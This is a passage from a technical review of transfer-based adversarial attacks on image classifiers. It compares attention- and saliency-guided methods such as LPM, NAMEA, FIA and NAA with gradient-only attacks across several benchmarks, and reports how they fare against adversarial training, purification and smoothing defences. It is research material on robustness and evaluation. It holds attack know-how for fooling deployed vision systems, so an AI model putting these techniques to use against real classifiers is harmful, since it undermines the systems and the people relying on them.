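Of the papers discussed here, Li and Shao's departs furthest from the shared-feature argument, because they hold that both the main and the secondary features are specific to each network. But AAA still requires the surrogate to have learned the features the victim uses, even if the surrogate gives them little weight at first. The attack also assumes that the surrogate's map on a damaged face resembles another network's map on an intact one. Li and Shao support this assumption with a visual comparison of a few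 maps.

### Dropping what only the surrogate uses

Wei and Zhao (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, keep the shared-feature argument and try to remove the parts of the image where it fails. Their smoothed gradient maps for ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and VGG-16 all concentrated on similar regions of the object, but each also had bright spots of its own, often in the background. They think networks differ there because training labels tie the object to the class but leave the background undetermined.

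One network's map can't show which of its highlighted regions matter only to that network. Wei and Zhao therefore use three other networks that the attacker owns, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161, which they call simulated models. Their method, Learnable Patch-wise Mask (LPM), searches for a mask that hides about a tenth of the image in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A mask is good if an attack computed on the masked image also fools the simulated models.

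The search is evolutionary. It begins with 40 random masks and runs a ten-step attack with each. It then scores each mask by the cross-entropy losses $L_i$ of the simulated models on the resulting image, where a lower score is better:

$$\phi = -\sum_i L_i + \sum_i \big(L_i - \bar L\big)^2$$

The first term rewards high losses and the second penalises uneven ones. Lower scores are better. Losses of 3, 3 and 3 give −9, while 1, 1 and 7 give −9 + 24 = 15, so the search avoids masks that work on only one simulated model. But the penalty can also rank a stronger attack below a weaker one. Losses of 4, 4 and 8 give about −5.3, which is worse than −9 even though the loss is higher on every model.

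The search makes 12 new masks by combining pairs of the best ones, keeping the patches where the two match and choosing the others at random. It adds 28 random masks, keeps the best 40 of the old and new masks, and repeats this ten times. One search takes about 4,000 gradient computations on the surrogate, compared with ten for the attack.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, LPM raised the average success rate on four undefended victims from 22.3% to 28.4% for I-FGSM and from 43.1% to 55.5% for MI-FGSM. Wei and Zhao also report that I-FGSM reached 25.3% with random masks, so about half of LPM's gain for that attack can be achieved without knowing which regions the networks share.

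In example images, the hidden patches gathered in the background as the search went on. This fits the explanation and is so far the best sign that the masks find private regions. Wei and Zhao also measured how tightly the bright pixels in a saliency map cluster, and for Inception-v3 this measure rose from 0.179 to 0.212 once the mask was in place. But a more compact map isn't necessarily shared between networks, since three networks could each have a compact map in a different place.

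The comparison with ordinary MI-FGSM also favors LPM because LPM uses four networks instead of one. An attacker with four networks could attack them all together, which transferred well when Dong and colleagues tried it with three. LPM can be added to such an ensemble, but how much it helps depends on the rest of the attack. With three surrogates and several input transformations, it raised the average success rate on eight vision transformers from 76.5% to 83.8%. With the strongest base attack in the same test, the average rose only from 85.9% to 86.5%.

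### Using the areas outside the map

Convolutional networks and vision transformers may differ more in which image regions they use than two convolutional networks do. Zou and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images, found the regions that Grad-CAM marked as important to ResNet-18, and replaced them with random noise. As they enlarged the noisy area, accuracy fell by up to 30% for other convolutional networks but by less than 10% for vision transformers. They conclude that transformers probably use the areas that ResNet-18 ignores, and vice versa.

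Transformers might instead be more robust to noise anywhere in the image. Replacing a randomly chosen area of the same size would test this. If the transformers lost as little accuracy with a random area, the result would not show which regions they use.

The attack, NAMEA, uses two convolutional surrogates, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, and two small transformers. Each of its ten outer steps contains two series of 16 small trial steps, and every trial step uses one surrogate picked at random. The first series follows the gradient for the whole image. The second does the same after replacing the chosen surrogate's hot region with noise, so the gradient comes from what is left. The outer step then combines the last gradient from each series:

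$$g = g_{\text{whole}} + (1 - M) \odot g_{\text{rest}}$$

$M$ is 1 in the hot region and 0 elsewhere, so the second gradient changes only pixels outside that region. Zou and colleagues describe the first series as based on the attention areas, but their formulas apply no mask to it. They seem to rely on the plain gradient being strongest in those areas.

The table gives average success rates in per cent at a budget of 8/255, on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. SMER, which uses no attention map, also takes trial steps through one surrogate at a time.

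| Attack | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble, I-FGSM | 20.3 | 27.6 |
| SMER, I-FGSM | 32.6 | 38.7 |
| NAMEA, I-FGSM | 46.7 | 51.0 |
| SMER, momentum and resizing | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| NAMEA, momentum and resizing | 77.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA beats SMER by 12 to 14 points with I-FGSM and by about 5 with momentum and random resizing. Both attacks are much slower than the plain ensemble, which takes 0.03 seconds per image. NAMEA takes 0.91 seconds and SMER takes 0.70.

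Removing the second series lowered attack success by 9.2 points on average, and removing the first lowered it by 7.4. An attack that uses only the areas outside each surrogate's hot region thus transfers about as well as one that uses the whole image. This weakens the case for putting the perturbation where the map is hottest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because NAMEA also rescales the gradients inside the network in the second series, which adds about 2 points.

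In their second series, Zou and colleagues also tried other regions, a control that most papers on guided attacks lack. Keeping the hot region instead of the area outside it did worse, and so did keeping random patches of 56 by 56 pixels. But the random patches are a poor match in size, because one patch covers a sixteenth of a 224 by 224 image, while the area outside the hot region usually covers most of it. A random area of the same size would be a stricter test of whether the map matters.

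NAMEA also did better than a variant that replaced its masking with BSR's shuffling and rotation. But this variant used one copy per trial step, while BSR normally averages the gradients from 20 copies because each rearranged image gives an erratic gradient.

Zou and colleagues find that networks of the same kind have many hot regions in common, but they reject extending the argument about shared features from one kind of network to the other. NAMEA still uses each surrogate's map, but mainly to find the parts of the picture that an ordinary attack on that surrogate would neglect.

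## How guided attacks compare with gradient-only attacks

Most of the success rates above come from the papers that introduced the attacks, whose authors chose which attacks to compare against, the surrogates and the settings. In 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that gives dozens of attacks the same test. The best guided attacks in the benchmark fool unseen models more than twice as often as MI-FGSM, but several attacks that use no attention or saliency map do even better.

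### The same test for every attack

The benchmark uses 1,000 ImageNet-like images, reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Every iterative attack takes ten steps of 1.6/255 within a budget of 16/255. The benchmark also includes three other undefended convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four undefended vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended models. Attacks that change the loss or the input use the momentum update of MI-FGSM unless they have their own update rule.

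The published averages cover all thirteen models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. An attack that always fools the surrogate gets 7.7 points of its average from that alone, more than a quarter of I-FGSM's 27.7%. PGN and MEF, the two strongest gradient-only attacks in their category, average 70.6% and 77.5%. Some of the printed averages are wrong. For example, FIA's is printed as 38.6%, but its thirteen rates average 41.0%.

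The table therefore gives new averages, in per cent, calculated from the rates for the seven ordinary models other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Map | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 29.3 | 12.3 | 19.6 |
| ATA | Grad-CAM, in the loss | 30.0 | 12.4 | 19.9 |
| TAIG | Integrated gradients | 41.7 | 21.3 | 30.0 |
| MI-FGSM | None | 49.6 | 22.8 | 34.3 |
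| FIA | Feature importance | 59.1 | 24.7 | 39.4 |
| NAA | Feature importance | 52.8 | 31.2 | 40.4 |
| MIG | Integrated gradients | 61.6 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| FMAA | Feature importance | 71.1 | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | None | 65.0 | 46.7 | 54.6 |
| DANAA | Feature importance | 79.6 | 41.3 | 57.7 |
| RPA | Feature importance | 82.7 | 52.2 | 65.3 |
| MuMoDIG | Integrated gradients | 84.1 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
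| PGN | None | 86.8 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| P2FA | Feature importance | 93.2 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| BFA | Feature importance | 90.4 | 73.5 | 80.7 |
| BSR | None | 94.4 | 77.1 | 84.5 |
| MEF | None | 93.6 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| OPS | None | 98.7 | 94.8 | 96.5 |

Excluding the surrogate and the defended models changes the ranking near the top. P2FA averages 69.3% over all thirteen models, slightly less than PGN, but beats PGN by 3.9 points on the seven that remain. BFA's lead over PGN grows from half a point to five points.

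FIA beats MI-FGSM by only 5.1 points overall. Most of that lead comes from the convolutional networks, where it gains 9.5 points, compared with 1.9 on the transformers. NAA shows the opposite pattern, gaining 3.2 points on the convolutional networks and 8.4 on the transformers. Later methods in the same family do much better on both kinds of network.

ATA gains almost nothing over I-FGSM, with the two attacks within 1.5 points of each other on each of the thirteen models. This suggests that the benchmark ran ATA without momentum and that the map term barely affected its steps. The term may have had too little weight here and too much in Wei and colleagues' test on transformers, in which case neither is a fair test of the idea.

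ATA's results don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that using attention maps as objectives can improve transfer. The Multi-Feature Attention Attack does considerably better, but its maps combine several layers, so its success is little evidence that a loss on a single heat map improves transfer.

### The strongest attacks without a map

VMI-FGSM replaces the gradient at the current image with a steadier estimate. It defines the "variance" of the gradient as the difference between the average gradient over nearby images $x'$ and the gradient at the image itself:

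$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(f(x'), y)\big] - \nabla L(f(x_t), y)$$

VMI-FGSM adds $V(x_t)$ to the plain gradient and puts the sum into the momentum rule. As Wang and colleagues write the rule, $V(x_t)$ is the average gradient at nearby images minus the plain gradient, so the plain gradient cancels and only the average remains. Suppose the gradient at one colour value is −1, but the gradients at three nearby images are 2, −1 and 2. Their average is 1, so $V$ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the sum is −1 + 2 = 1. VMI-FGSM therefore raises a value that I-FGSM would lower.

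PGN looks for an image where the surrogate's loss is high and also flat, meaning that small changes to the image barely affect the loss. Suppose the surrogate's loss reaches 10 on a narrow peak and 8 on a broad plateau, and the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted slightly. The victim's loss might then be only 2 for the image at the surrogate's peak, but it would still be about 8 for the image on the plateau.

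In outline, PGN subtracts a penalty for steepness and maximises $L - \lambda\|\nabla L\|_2$. The gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, collected in the Hessian matrix $H$, but a finite difference avoids computing them. With $u$ for the gradient scaled to unit length and $h$ for a small distance,

$$\nabla L(x) - \lambda H u \;\approx\; (1-\delta)\,\nabla L(x) + \delta\,\nabla L(x - hu), \qquad \delta = \lambda/h$$

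Written this way, the penalty mixes the current gradient with the gradient from a point slightly lower on the slope. If a colour value has a gradient of 1 at the current image and −3 at the lower point, then with $\delta = 0.5$ the mixture is −1 and the attack changes direction. If the gradients are 4 and 1, the mixture is 2.5 and the direction stays the same. The penalty therefore reverses the attack's direction where the gradient changes quickly, much as averaging does.

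*Transferability Bound Theory*, by Fan, Li and colleagues, calls it a "prevailing belief" that flatter adversarial examples transfer better. The benchmark gives this some support, but flatness can't be the whole explanation. GNP and PGN both penalise the size of the gradient through a finite difference, yet GNP averages only 42.7% on the seven victims, compared with PGN's 75.7%.

MEF goes further than PGN by searching for the nearby images where the loss is worst for the attacker and then improving the attack there. It saves computation by reusing gradients from one step in the other. It beats BFA by 6.0 points on average and by 15.7 points on ViT, the hardest of the seven victims for both attacks. P2FA beats MEF by 2.6 points on VGG-16 and 3.5 points on MobileNet-v2. So the best guided attacks can compete with the best gradient-only attacks on convolutional victims but fall behind on the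 networks that differ most from the surrogate.

OPS, the most successful attack in the table, combines many random transformations of the input with random perturbations of the adversarial image and accumulates the gradients. It fools ViT 90.6% of the time, compared with 52.7% for BFA, the best guided attack in the table. OPS uses only the classification loss and varied inputs, so a ResNet-50 contains enough information to attack a transformer, but the guided attacks fail to extract it.

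### Why the results for FIA disagree

FIA's small lead in the benchmark is hard to reconcile with its original paper, where it roughly doubled the success of MI-FGSM. Both comparisons use the same baseline, so a weak baseline can't explain the difference. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an independent evaluation of 23 attacks, agrees much better with the original paper.

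Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images that all their undefended models classified correctly, again with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. They implemented only the core of each method, without its designers' extra techniques. The table gives some of their success rates in per cent. DI, which the 2026 benchmark calls DIM, randomly resizes and pads the image. ILA works on one internal layer without importance weights.

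| Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 79.6 | 72.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 55.8 | 85.7 | 78.1 |
| Variance tuning | 67.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| DI | 69.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| ILA | 72.3 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| NAA | 85.0 | 96.7 | 95.3 |
| FIA | 88.4 | 97.5 | 97.1 |

FIA fools Inception-v3 in 88.4% of cases here but in 40.2% in the 2026 benchmark, with the same surrogate architecture and budget. MI-FGSM's success rate also drops, from 55.8% to 37.4%. The benchmark's conditions are evidently harder in general, but that accounts for perhaps 18 points of FIA's 48-point drop.

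The number of steps is one possible cause. Zhao and colleagues gave the feature-level attacks 50 steps to let them converge, but FIA's designers got good results with ten. The surrogate is an unlikely cause. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared FIA with I-FGSM on ten surrogates. FIA's gains were largest with ResNet-50 and VGG-19, at about 19 points each, but only about 6 points with EfficientNetV2 and Swin.

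The choice of layer is a more likely explanation. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, attacks on a middle stage of ResNet-50 always transferred best, and attacks on the last stage did much worse. They chose the middle stage after seeing results on the same three victim models, so their success rates are somewhat optimistic. FIA's original paper recommends layers for four surrogates but not for ResNet-50, so anyone who runs FIA on ResNet-50 has to choose a layer independently. NAA's settings in the benchmark also seem unsuitable, because it fools ResNet-50 itself only 84.7% of the time despite having full access to it.

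The benchmark's rates for FIA and NAA therefore probably understate what the methods can do. Even in the more favourable evaluation, though, DI, a simple technique from 2019, slightly beats FIA on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, where there is little room left for improvement. FIA is clearly ahead only on Inception-v3, the hardest of the three victims. PGN, MEF, BFA and P2FA are all newer than this evaluation, so it can't show how the best guided attacks compare with the best map-free ones.

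Zhao and colleagues also recorded the correct class's rank among the victim's 1,000 classes after each attack. On Inception-v3, its average rank was 237 after FIA, 123 after NAA and 41 after DI. On DenseNet-121, it was 399 after FIA and 118 after DI. Success rates don't reflect this difference, because an attack counts as a success whether the correct class falls to second place or to five hundredth. FIA's larger effect on these two models fits its design, since it keeps weakening the object's features after the classification has changed. On VGG-19, however, the order reverses, with an average rank of 35 after FIA and 132 after DI.

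All the attacks have the same max-norm limit, but their perturbations differ in overall size. Judging by the reported signal-to-noise ratios, FIA's root-mean-square change is about 18% smaller than MI-FGSM's, so a larger perturbation doesn't explain its lead over MI-FGSM. FIA's change is about 18% larger than DI's, so size could account for a little of its lead over DI on Inception-v3.

### Counting the gradients

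The 2026 benchmark fixes the number of steps at ten, but attacks differ greatly in how much they compute. FIA computes 40 gradients, 30 of them on masked copies, while MI-FGSM computes ten.

Counting gradients overstates the difference, because each of FIA's gradients skips part of the network. Its loss ends at a middle layer, so the attack steps don't use the layers above, and the backward passes that produce the weights stop at that same layer. By the earlier rule of thumb, a full forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a full backward pass takes 2. If the layer is halfway through the network's computation, each masked copy takes 1 + 1 = 2 units and each attack step takes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The total is 60 + 15 = 75 units, compared with 30 for MI-FGSM.

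VMI-FGSM leads FIA by 15 points in the benchmark, but its variance tuning takes far more computation. Li and colleagues count 20 gradients per step, which comes to 600 units over ten steps, or eight times FIA's total. DIM computes only one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM, and still averages 50.9% on the seven ordinary victims. That is 11.5 points better than FIA with less than half the computation, at least with the settings that the benchmark used for FIA.

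FMAA is closer to VMI-FGSM in computation, because it recomputes FIA's weights from 30 new copies at every step. On the same assumptions, it takes 615 units. FMAA averages 52.5% and VMI-FGSM 54.6%, but FMAA does better on the convolutional networks (71.1% against 65.0%) and worse on the transformers (38.6% against 46.7%). With a ResNet-50 surrogate, weighting the surrogate's features therefore seems to be a good use of computation only when the victim is a similar network.

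For a fair comparison, MI-FGSM should match the guided attack's computation by averaging over more altered copies of the input at each step, rather than by taking more steps. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with momentum converge within ten steps and that further steps can make them worse. In the same evaluation, every attack that transforms the input improved as the number of copies grew.

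Giving each method the same number of copies per step can also reverse a ranking. In the 2026 benchmark, Admix, which normally averages many copies per step, leads DIM by 10 points on the seven ordinary victims. When Zhao and colleagues gave both methods five copies per step, DI averaged 89.3% on their three victims and Admix 74.5%. DI beat every later input transformation they tested. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), a later version of this evaluation, concludes that unfair settings within each category had produced misleading results.

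Papers on gradient-only attacks have the same problem. Wang and colleagues point out that several methods published after VMI-FGSM fail to beat it. They also criticise papers that compare input transformations with gradient-based attacks, since transformations usually do better.

### Adding guidance to a strong attack

A guided attack that loses to a strong gradient-only attack can still be useful if combining the two works better than either alone. Li and colleagues tested this in their TA-Bench benchmark. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. Five of the ten are convolutional, four are transformers, and the last is MLP-Mixer. The budget was 8/255, half the usual one, and each attack ran for 100 steps.

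The search for a strong starting point covered combinations of input changes and optimisers. The best combination adds random noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image at random, and uses look-ahead momentum. It makes only one altered copy of the image per step, so it needs no more gradient computations than I-FGSM.

They then added each feature-level attack to I-FGSM and to this stronger combination. TA-Bench reports the accuracy that remains under attack. Every network classified the clean images correctly, so the success rate is 100 minus this accuracy. The table shows these rates in per cent, averaged over all ten surrogates. ILA++ is a refined version of ILA.

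| Added method | With I-FGSM | With the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 57.6 |
| TAP | 8.8 | 48.5 |
| ILA++ | 20.2 | 58.5 |
| FIA | 19.9 | 45.9 |
| NAA | 27.4 | 57.4 |

NAA more than triples the success rate of I-FGSM, the best result among these methods with a weak optimiser. With the strong optimiser, NAA adds nothing on average and FIA lowers the success rate by nearly 12 points. Varying the input, which needs no map, raises I-FGSM's success rate from 8.4% to 57.6%, a much larger gain than NAA's.

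NAA improves results with some surrogates, though not on average. With the strong combination, it adds 5.3 points when the surrogate is MLP-Mixer and 4.0 when it is Inception-v3, but loses 2.3 points with ResNet-50 and about 2 on average with the four transformers. An attacker who could choose the method for each surrogate would therefore gain something from NAA.

In FIA's original tests, by contrast, adding it to a map-free combination gained about 12 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. In TA-Bench, the same surrogate gives 41.4% without FIA and 41.6% with it. The two tests differ in the budget, the number of steps, the victims and the strength of the combination, any of which could matter. Li and colleagues tuned each method's settings for each surrogate on 500 separate images, so bad settings are a less likely explanation than in the 2026 benchmark. They tuned on the same networks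 they later used as victims, which should, if anything, have favoured the methods. The main conclusions stayed the same on 15 further victims.

FIA might work poorly with changes to the input partly because each of its weights belongs to one channel and one position in the feature grid. In VGG-16, the grid that FIA attacks has one cell for every four pixels along each side, so shifting a 224 by 224 image by 16 pixels moves an object's features four cells away from the weights computed for them. FIA would then lower activations where the object used to be. This mismatch can't always outweigh the benefit of changing the input, because random resizing did help FIA in its original paper. Recomputing the weights on the altered image, or using one weight per channel, would test the idea.

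Some changes inside the surrogate still help when the optimiser is strong. Pay No Attention (PNA), which blocks the gradient through a transformer's attention weights, raised the success rate from 63.4% to 80.2% with the transformer DeiT-B as the surrogate. Random changes to the input may not remove the part of the gradient that PNA blocks, which would explain why the two methods work better together.

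BlackboxBench, a public leaderboard, has results for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller. ILA raises the average success rate from its baseline's 23.9% to 41.5%. LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it during that training, reaches 75.7%. As in TA-Bench, working on internal features helps a basic attack, but other improvements can help more.

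### Whether the map does the work

Many guided attacks average gradients over altered copies of the image, so comparing them with I-FGSM or MI-FGSM can't isolate the map's contribution. Li and colleagues tested that contribution for TAIG, which steps in the direction of an integrated-gradients map. They built an attack that darkens the image and adds noise in the same way, then averages the same number of gradients without turning them into a map. On average over the ten surrogates, this simpler attack did better than TAIG.

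Variance tuning and a method that reduces interactions between parts of the perturbation also performed worse than matched baselines. Li and colleagues conclude that averaging over altered inputs may explain why all three methods are effective. This is unsurprising for TAIG, because the sign function discards most of the map. The conclusion is also consistent with the near-tie between MIG and the scale-invariant method in the 2026 benchmark.

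The result doesn't carry over directly to FIA and its successors, because TAIG takes the direction of each step from the altered copies, while FIA uses them only to set the weights and then uses the whole image for every step. Changing the copies could therefore improve FIA only by improving the weights.

RPA keeps FIA's loss but estimates the weights by hiding patches instead of single pixels. In the 2026 benchmark, this raises the average success rate on the seven ordinary victims from 39.4% to 65.3%. Part of the difference may come from FIA's unfavourable settings, but the gain still suggests that the weights matter.

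MaskBlock offers a rough comparison without weights. It hides blocks of the image in turn and accumulates the ordinary classification gradients. It averages 39.9%, 25 points below RPA, which suggests that the weights help beyond the masking itself. The comparison can't show how much they help, because the two attacks also differ in the number, size and arrangement of the masks. A proper control would average the pixel gradients of RPA's own masked copies at each step.

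An attack can also gain from using internal features without estimating which of them matter. ILPD mixes the features of the clean and altered images and uses no importance weights. It averages 69.7% on the seven ordinary victims, more than FIA, NAA, FMAA, DANAA or RPA. BFA and P2FA are the only importance-weighted attacks in the table that beat it, by about 10 points each. The benchmark doesn't test those two without their weights, so their lead could come from the weights or from other parts of their methods.

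In the earlier tests with random and fixed masks, maps that select regions or frequencies mostly contributed little, although the test by Zou and colleagues was more favourable. In the 2026 benchmark, Wei and Zhao's learned masks average 36.7%, compared with 39.9% for MaskBlock's fixed pattern, even though the learned masks require a search with several extra networks. However, MaskBlock uses more gradients during the attack itself.

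None of the guided attacks described above comes with a test that shuffles its map or replaces it with one from another image. Such a test would be easy to run on FIA because it needs no additional gradients. Shuffling the weights among positions within each channel would preserve how strongly the attack acts on the channel and remove only the location information. If a channel has weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0 at four positions, the shuffled version might be 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.9. If the attack transferred equally well with shuffled weights, its success would depend on which channels the surrogate uses, not on where the object is.

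A separate test could replace the attack's own weights with weights from another photograph. Weights from a photograph of the same class would preserve the features the model usually relies on to recognize that class, but not what matters in this particular image. If they worked as well as the attack's own weights, the benefit would come from general knowledge of the class. Weights from a photograph of a different class should do clearly worse. If they didn't, the benefit would come from disturbing the layer in almost any structured way.

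Some evidence also suggests that better maps don't make a network a better surrogate. Zhao and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with five versions of it that other researchers had altered to improve transfer. They measured how well each network's Grad-CAM maps explained its decisions by checking how the class score changed when the network saw mainly the highlighted region. Across the six networks, better transfer mostly went with less faithful maps and lower accuracy. This weakens Chen and colleagues' suggestion that VGG-19 transfers well because its heat maps are clear. Six related networks are a small sample, and the attacks did not use the maps. But a guided attack takes its map and its gradient from the same surrogate, so choosing a surrogate for its clear maps could make the gradient transfer less well.

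## Guided attacks against defended models

The comparisons so far mostly involve undefended victim models. A defence can change which attack transfers best and how much the surrogate's attention or saliency map helps.

### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training changes the victim itself by training it on perturbed images. As Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, write it, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

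$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, usually approximated with a few gradient steps. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images.

Input purification cleans the image, for example with JPEG compression or a denoising network, before passing it to the unchanged classifier. Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common answer. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that smoothing has a provable guarantee but takes a lot of computation. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$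 can change that answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 64$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 and $p = 0.99$, the guarantee covers norms up to about 150. Attack on Attention (AoA) used perturbations with a norm of about 2,700, so the guarantee does not cover them, although smoothing may still help.

An adversarially trained victim probably relies on different features from an ordinary surrogate. During adversarial training, relying on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described raises the loss, so the model learns to rely more on features that survive a perturbation. Suppose a perturbation within the budget can lower a shape feature $r$ by 0.2 and a texture feature $n$ by 2. If an ordinary surrogate has the score $2r + n$, the shape change lowers its score by 0.4 and the texture change lowers it by 2, so its gradient and map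 both emphasise the texture. If a defended victim has the score $3r$, changing the texture does not affect its score.

Purification and smoothing pose a different problem. The classifier behind a purifier may be ordinary, so the surrogate's map can still point to the right features, but the perturbation has to survive purification.

### Early results with FIA

In 2021, Wang, Guo and colleagues tested the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) on five adversarially trained Inception networks. The main gradient-only attack they compared it with was PITIDIM, which spreads the perturbation over patches, resizes the image at random and smooths the gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Ens-IncRes-v2, the hardest of the five networks to fool, as the target, the success rate was 23.5% for FIA, 31.4% for PITIDIM and 50.9% for the two combined.

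The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five defended victims.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | PITIDIM | FIA | FIA with PITIDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15.9 | 39.5 | 43.8 | 60.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 22.4 | 53.8 | 48.1 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 33.5 | 54.4 | 60.0 | 66.5 |
| VGG-16 | 59.8 | 51.0 | 83.3 | 74.1 |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, adding PITIDIM made FIA worse. Against Adv-Inc-v3, for example, it lowered the rate from 87.8% to 74.7%. PITIDIM alone also does worse than plain MI-FGSM from this surrogate, so the combination with FIA doesn't seem to be the cause. One likely cause is gradient smoothing. Adding smoothing to MI-FGSM without the other two techniques raised the average from 15.9% to 28.7% with Inception-v3 but lowered it from 59.8% to 50.2% with VGG-16. Perhaps VGG-16's gradients are already coarse enough that smoothing mostly removes useful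 detail. PITIDIM also runs without momentum in these tests, which may weaken it.

FIA's success rates against defended models were measured with a drop rate below its usual 30%, so an attacker who wants the same results has to know or guess whether the victim has a defence.

Adding surrogates helped less than choosing a good one. When Wang, Guo and colleagues used two ResNets and two VGG networks together as surrogates, FIA's success rate averaged 86.6% across the five victim models, only 3.3 points higher than with VGG-16 alone. Random resizing with momentum, the best gradient-only attack in that test, averaged 78.4%.

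### DAmageNet and the error on clean images

Chen and colleagues made a public test set, DAmageNet, by attacking VGG-19 with AoA and the scale-invariant method (SI), starting from all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Each altered image keeps the file name of its original, so anyone can look up the labels and test a classifier without running an attack.

All 13 undefended networks in their test misclassified more than 85% of DAmageNet. Five adversarially trained networks misclassified between 70.7% and 82.2%. These error rates include images that each network gets wrong anyway. If $E_{\text{clean}}$ is the error rate on the original images and $E_{\text{adv}}$ the rate on the altered ones, both in per cent, the share of correct answers that the attack destroys is about

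$$\frac{E_{\text{adv}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{100 - E_{\text{clean}}}$$

This assumes that an image the network already misclassified stays misclassified. The last column of the table gives the formula's results for the error rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Network | Clean error (%) | Error on DAmageNet (%) | Correct answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 96.1 | 95 |
| Inception-v3 | 22.5 | 89.8 | 87 |
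| NASNet-Large | 17.8 | 86.3 | 83 |
| Adv-Inc-v3 | 22.9 | 82.2 | 77 |
| Ens-IncRes-v2 | 20.4 | 70.7 | 63 |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 32.2 | 35.4 | 5 |

The last network combines adversarial training with blocks that remove noise from its internal features. It misclassifies 35.4% of the DAmageNet images, compared with 32.2% of the original photographs, so the attack raises its error rate by only 3.2 percentage points. An undefended ResNet-50 misclassifies 36.7% of the original photographs, which is more than this network gets wrong on DAmageNet.

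No comparable dataset was made with a gradient-only attack, so DAmageNet can't be used to isolate the attention map's contribution. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a smaller experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They combined SI with either PGD or AoA, so the two attacks differ mainly in their loss. The table gives the victim models' error rates in per cent.

| Victim | SI with PGD | SI with AoA |
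|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 31.5 | 53.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 48.7 | 64.6 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.1 | 44.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 18.2 | 18.7 |

The attention loss improves the attack more on the two adversarially trained Inception networks than on their ordinary versions, but it barely helps on the denoising network. That network's 18% error rate is puzzling. Chen and colleagues say they skipped images the victim misclassified, which should leave only errors caused by the attack. Yet very different losses gave nearly the same rate, as one would expect if most of the errors were ordinary mistakes. They may have skipped images the surrogate misclassified instead.

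Purifying the image weakened the guided attack less than the gradient-only one. On DenseNet-121, JPEG compression lowered the error rate by 16.1 points for SI with PGD, but by only 9.5 points for SI with AoA. With randomised smoothing, the adversarially trained Inception-v3 misclassified about 96% of the images whichever attack had produced them, so the noise added by smoothing probably caused most of these errors.

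### The benchmark's five defences

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues runs every attack against five defences: an adversarially trained model, three methods that clean the image before classification (HGD, NRP and DiffPure), and randomised smoothing. HGD cleans the image with a denoising network and DiffPure with a diffusion model. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. For comparison, the second column repeats the average over the seven ordinary victims. TIM is MI-FGSM with a smoothed gradient.

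| Attack | Ordinary victims | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 19.6 | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| FIA | 39.4 | 41.1 | 19.2 | 28.0 | 58.4 | 12.1 |
| MuMoDIG | 73.0 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 31.7 | 67.0 | 27.0 |
| PGN | 75.7 | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
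| P2FA | 79.6 | 43.9 | 66.3 | 32.2 | 79.5 | 22.2 |
| BFA | 80.7 | 44.6 | 78.0 | 33.0 | 79.7 | 26.0 |
| MEF | 86.7 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

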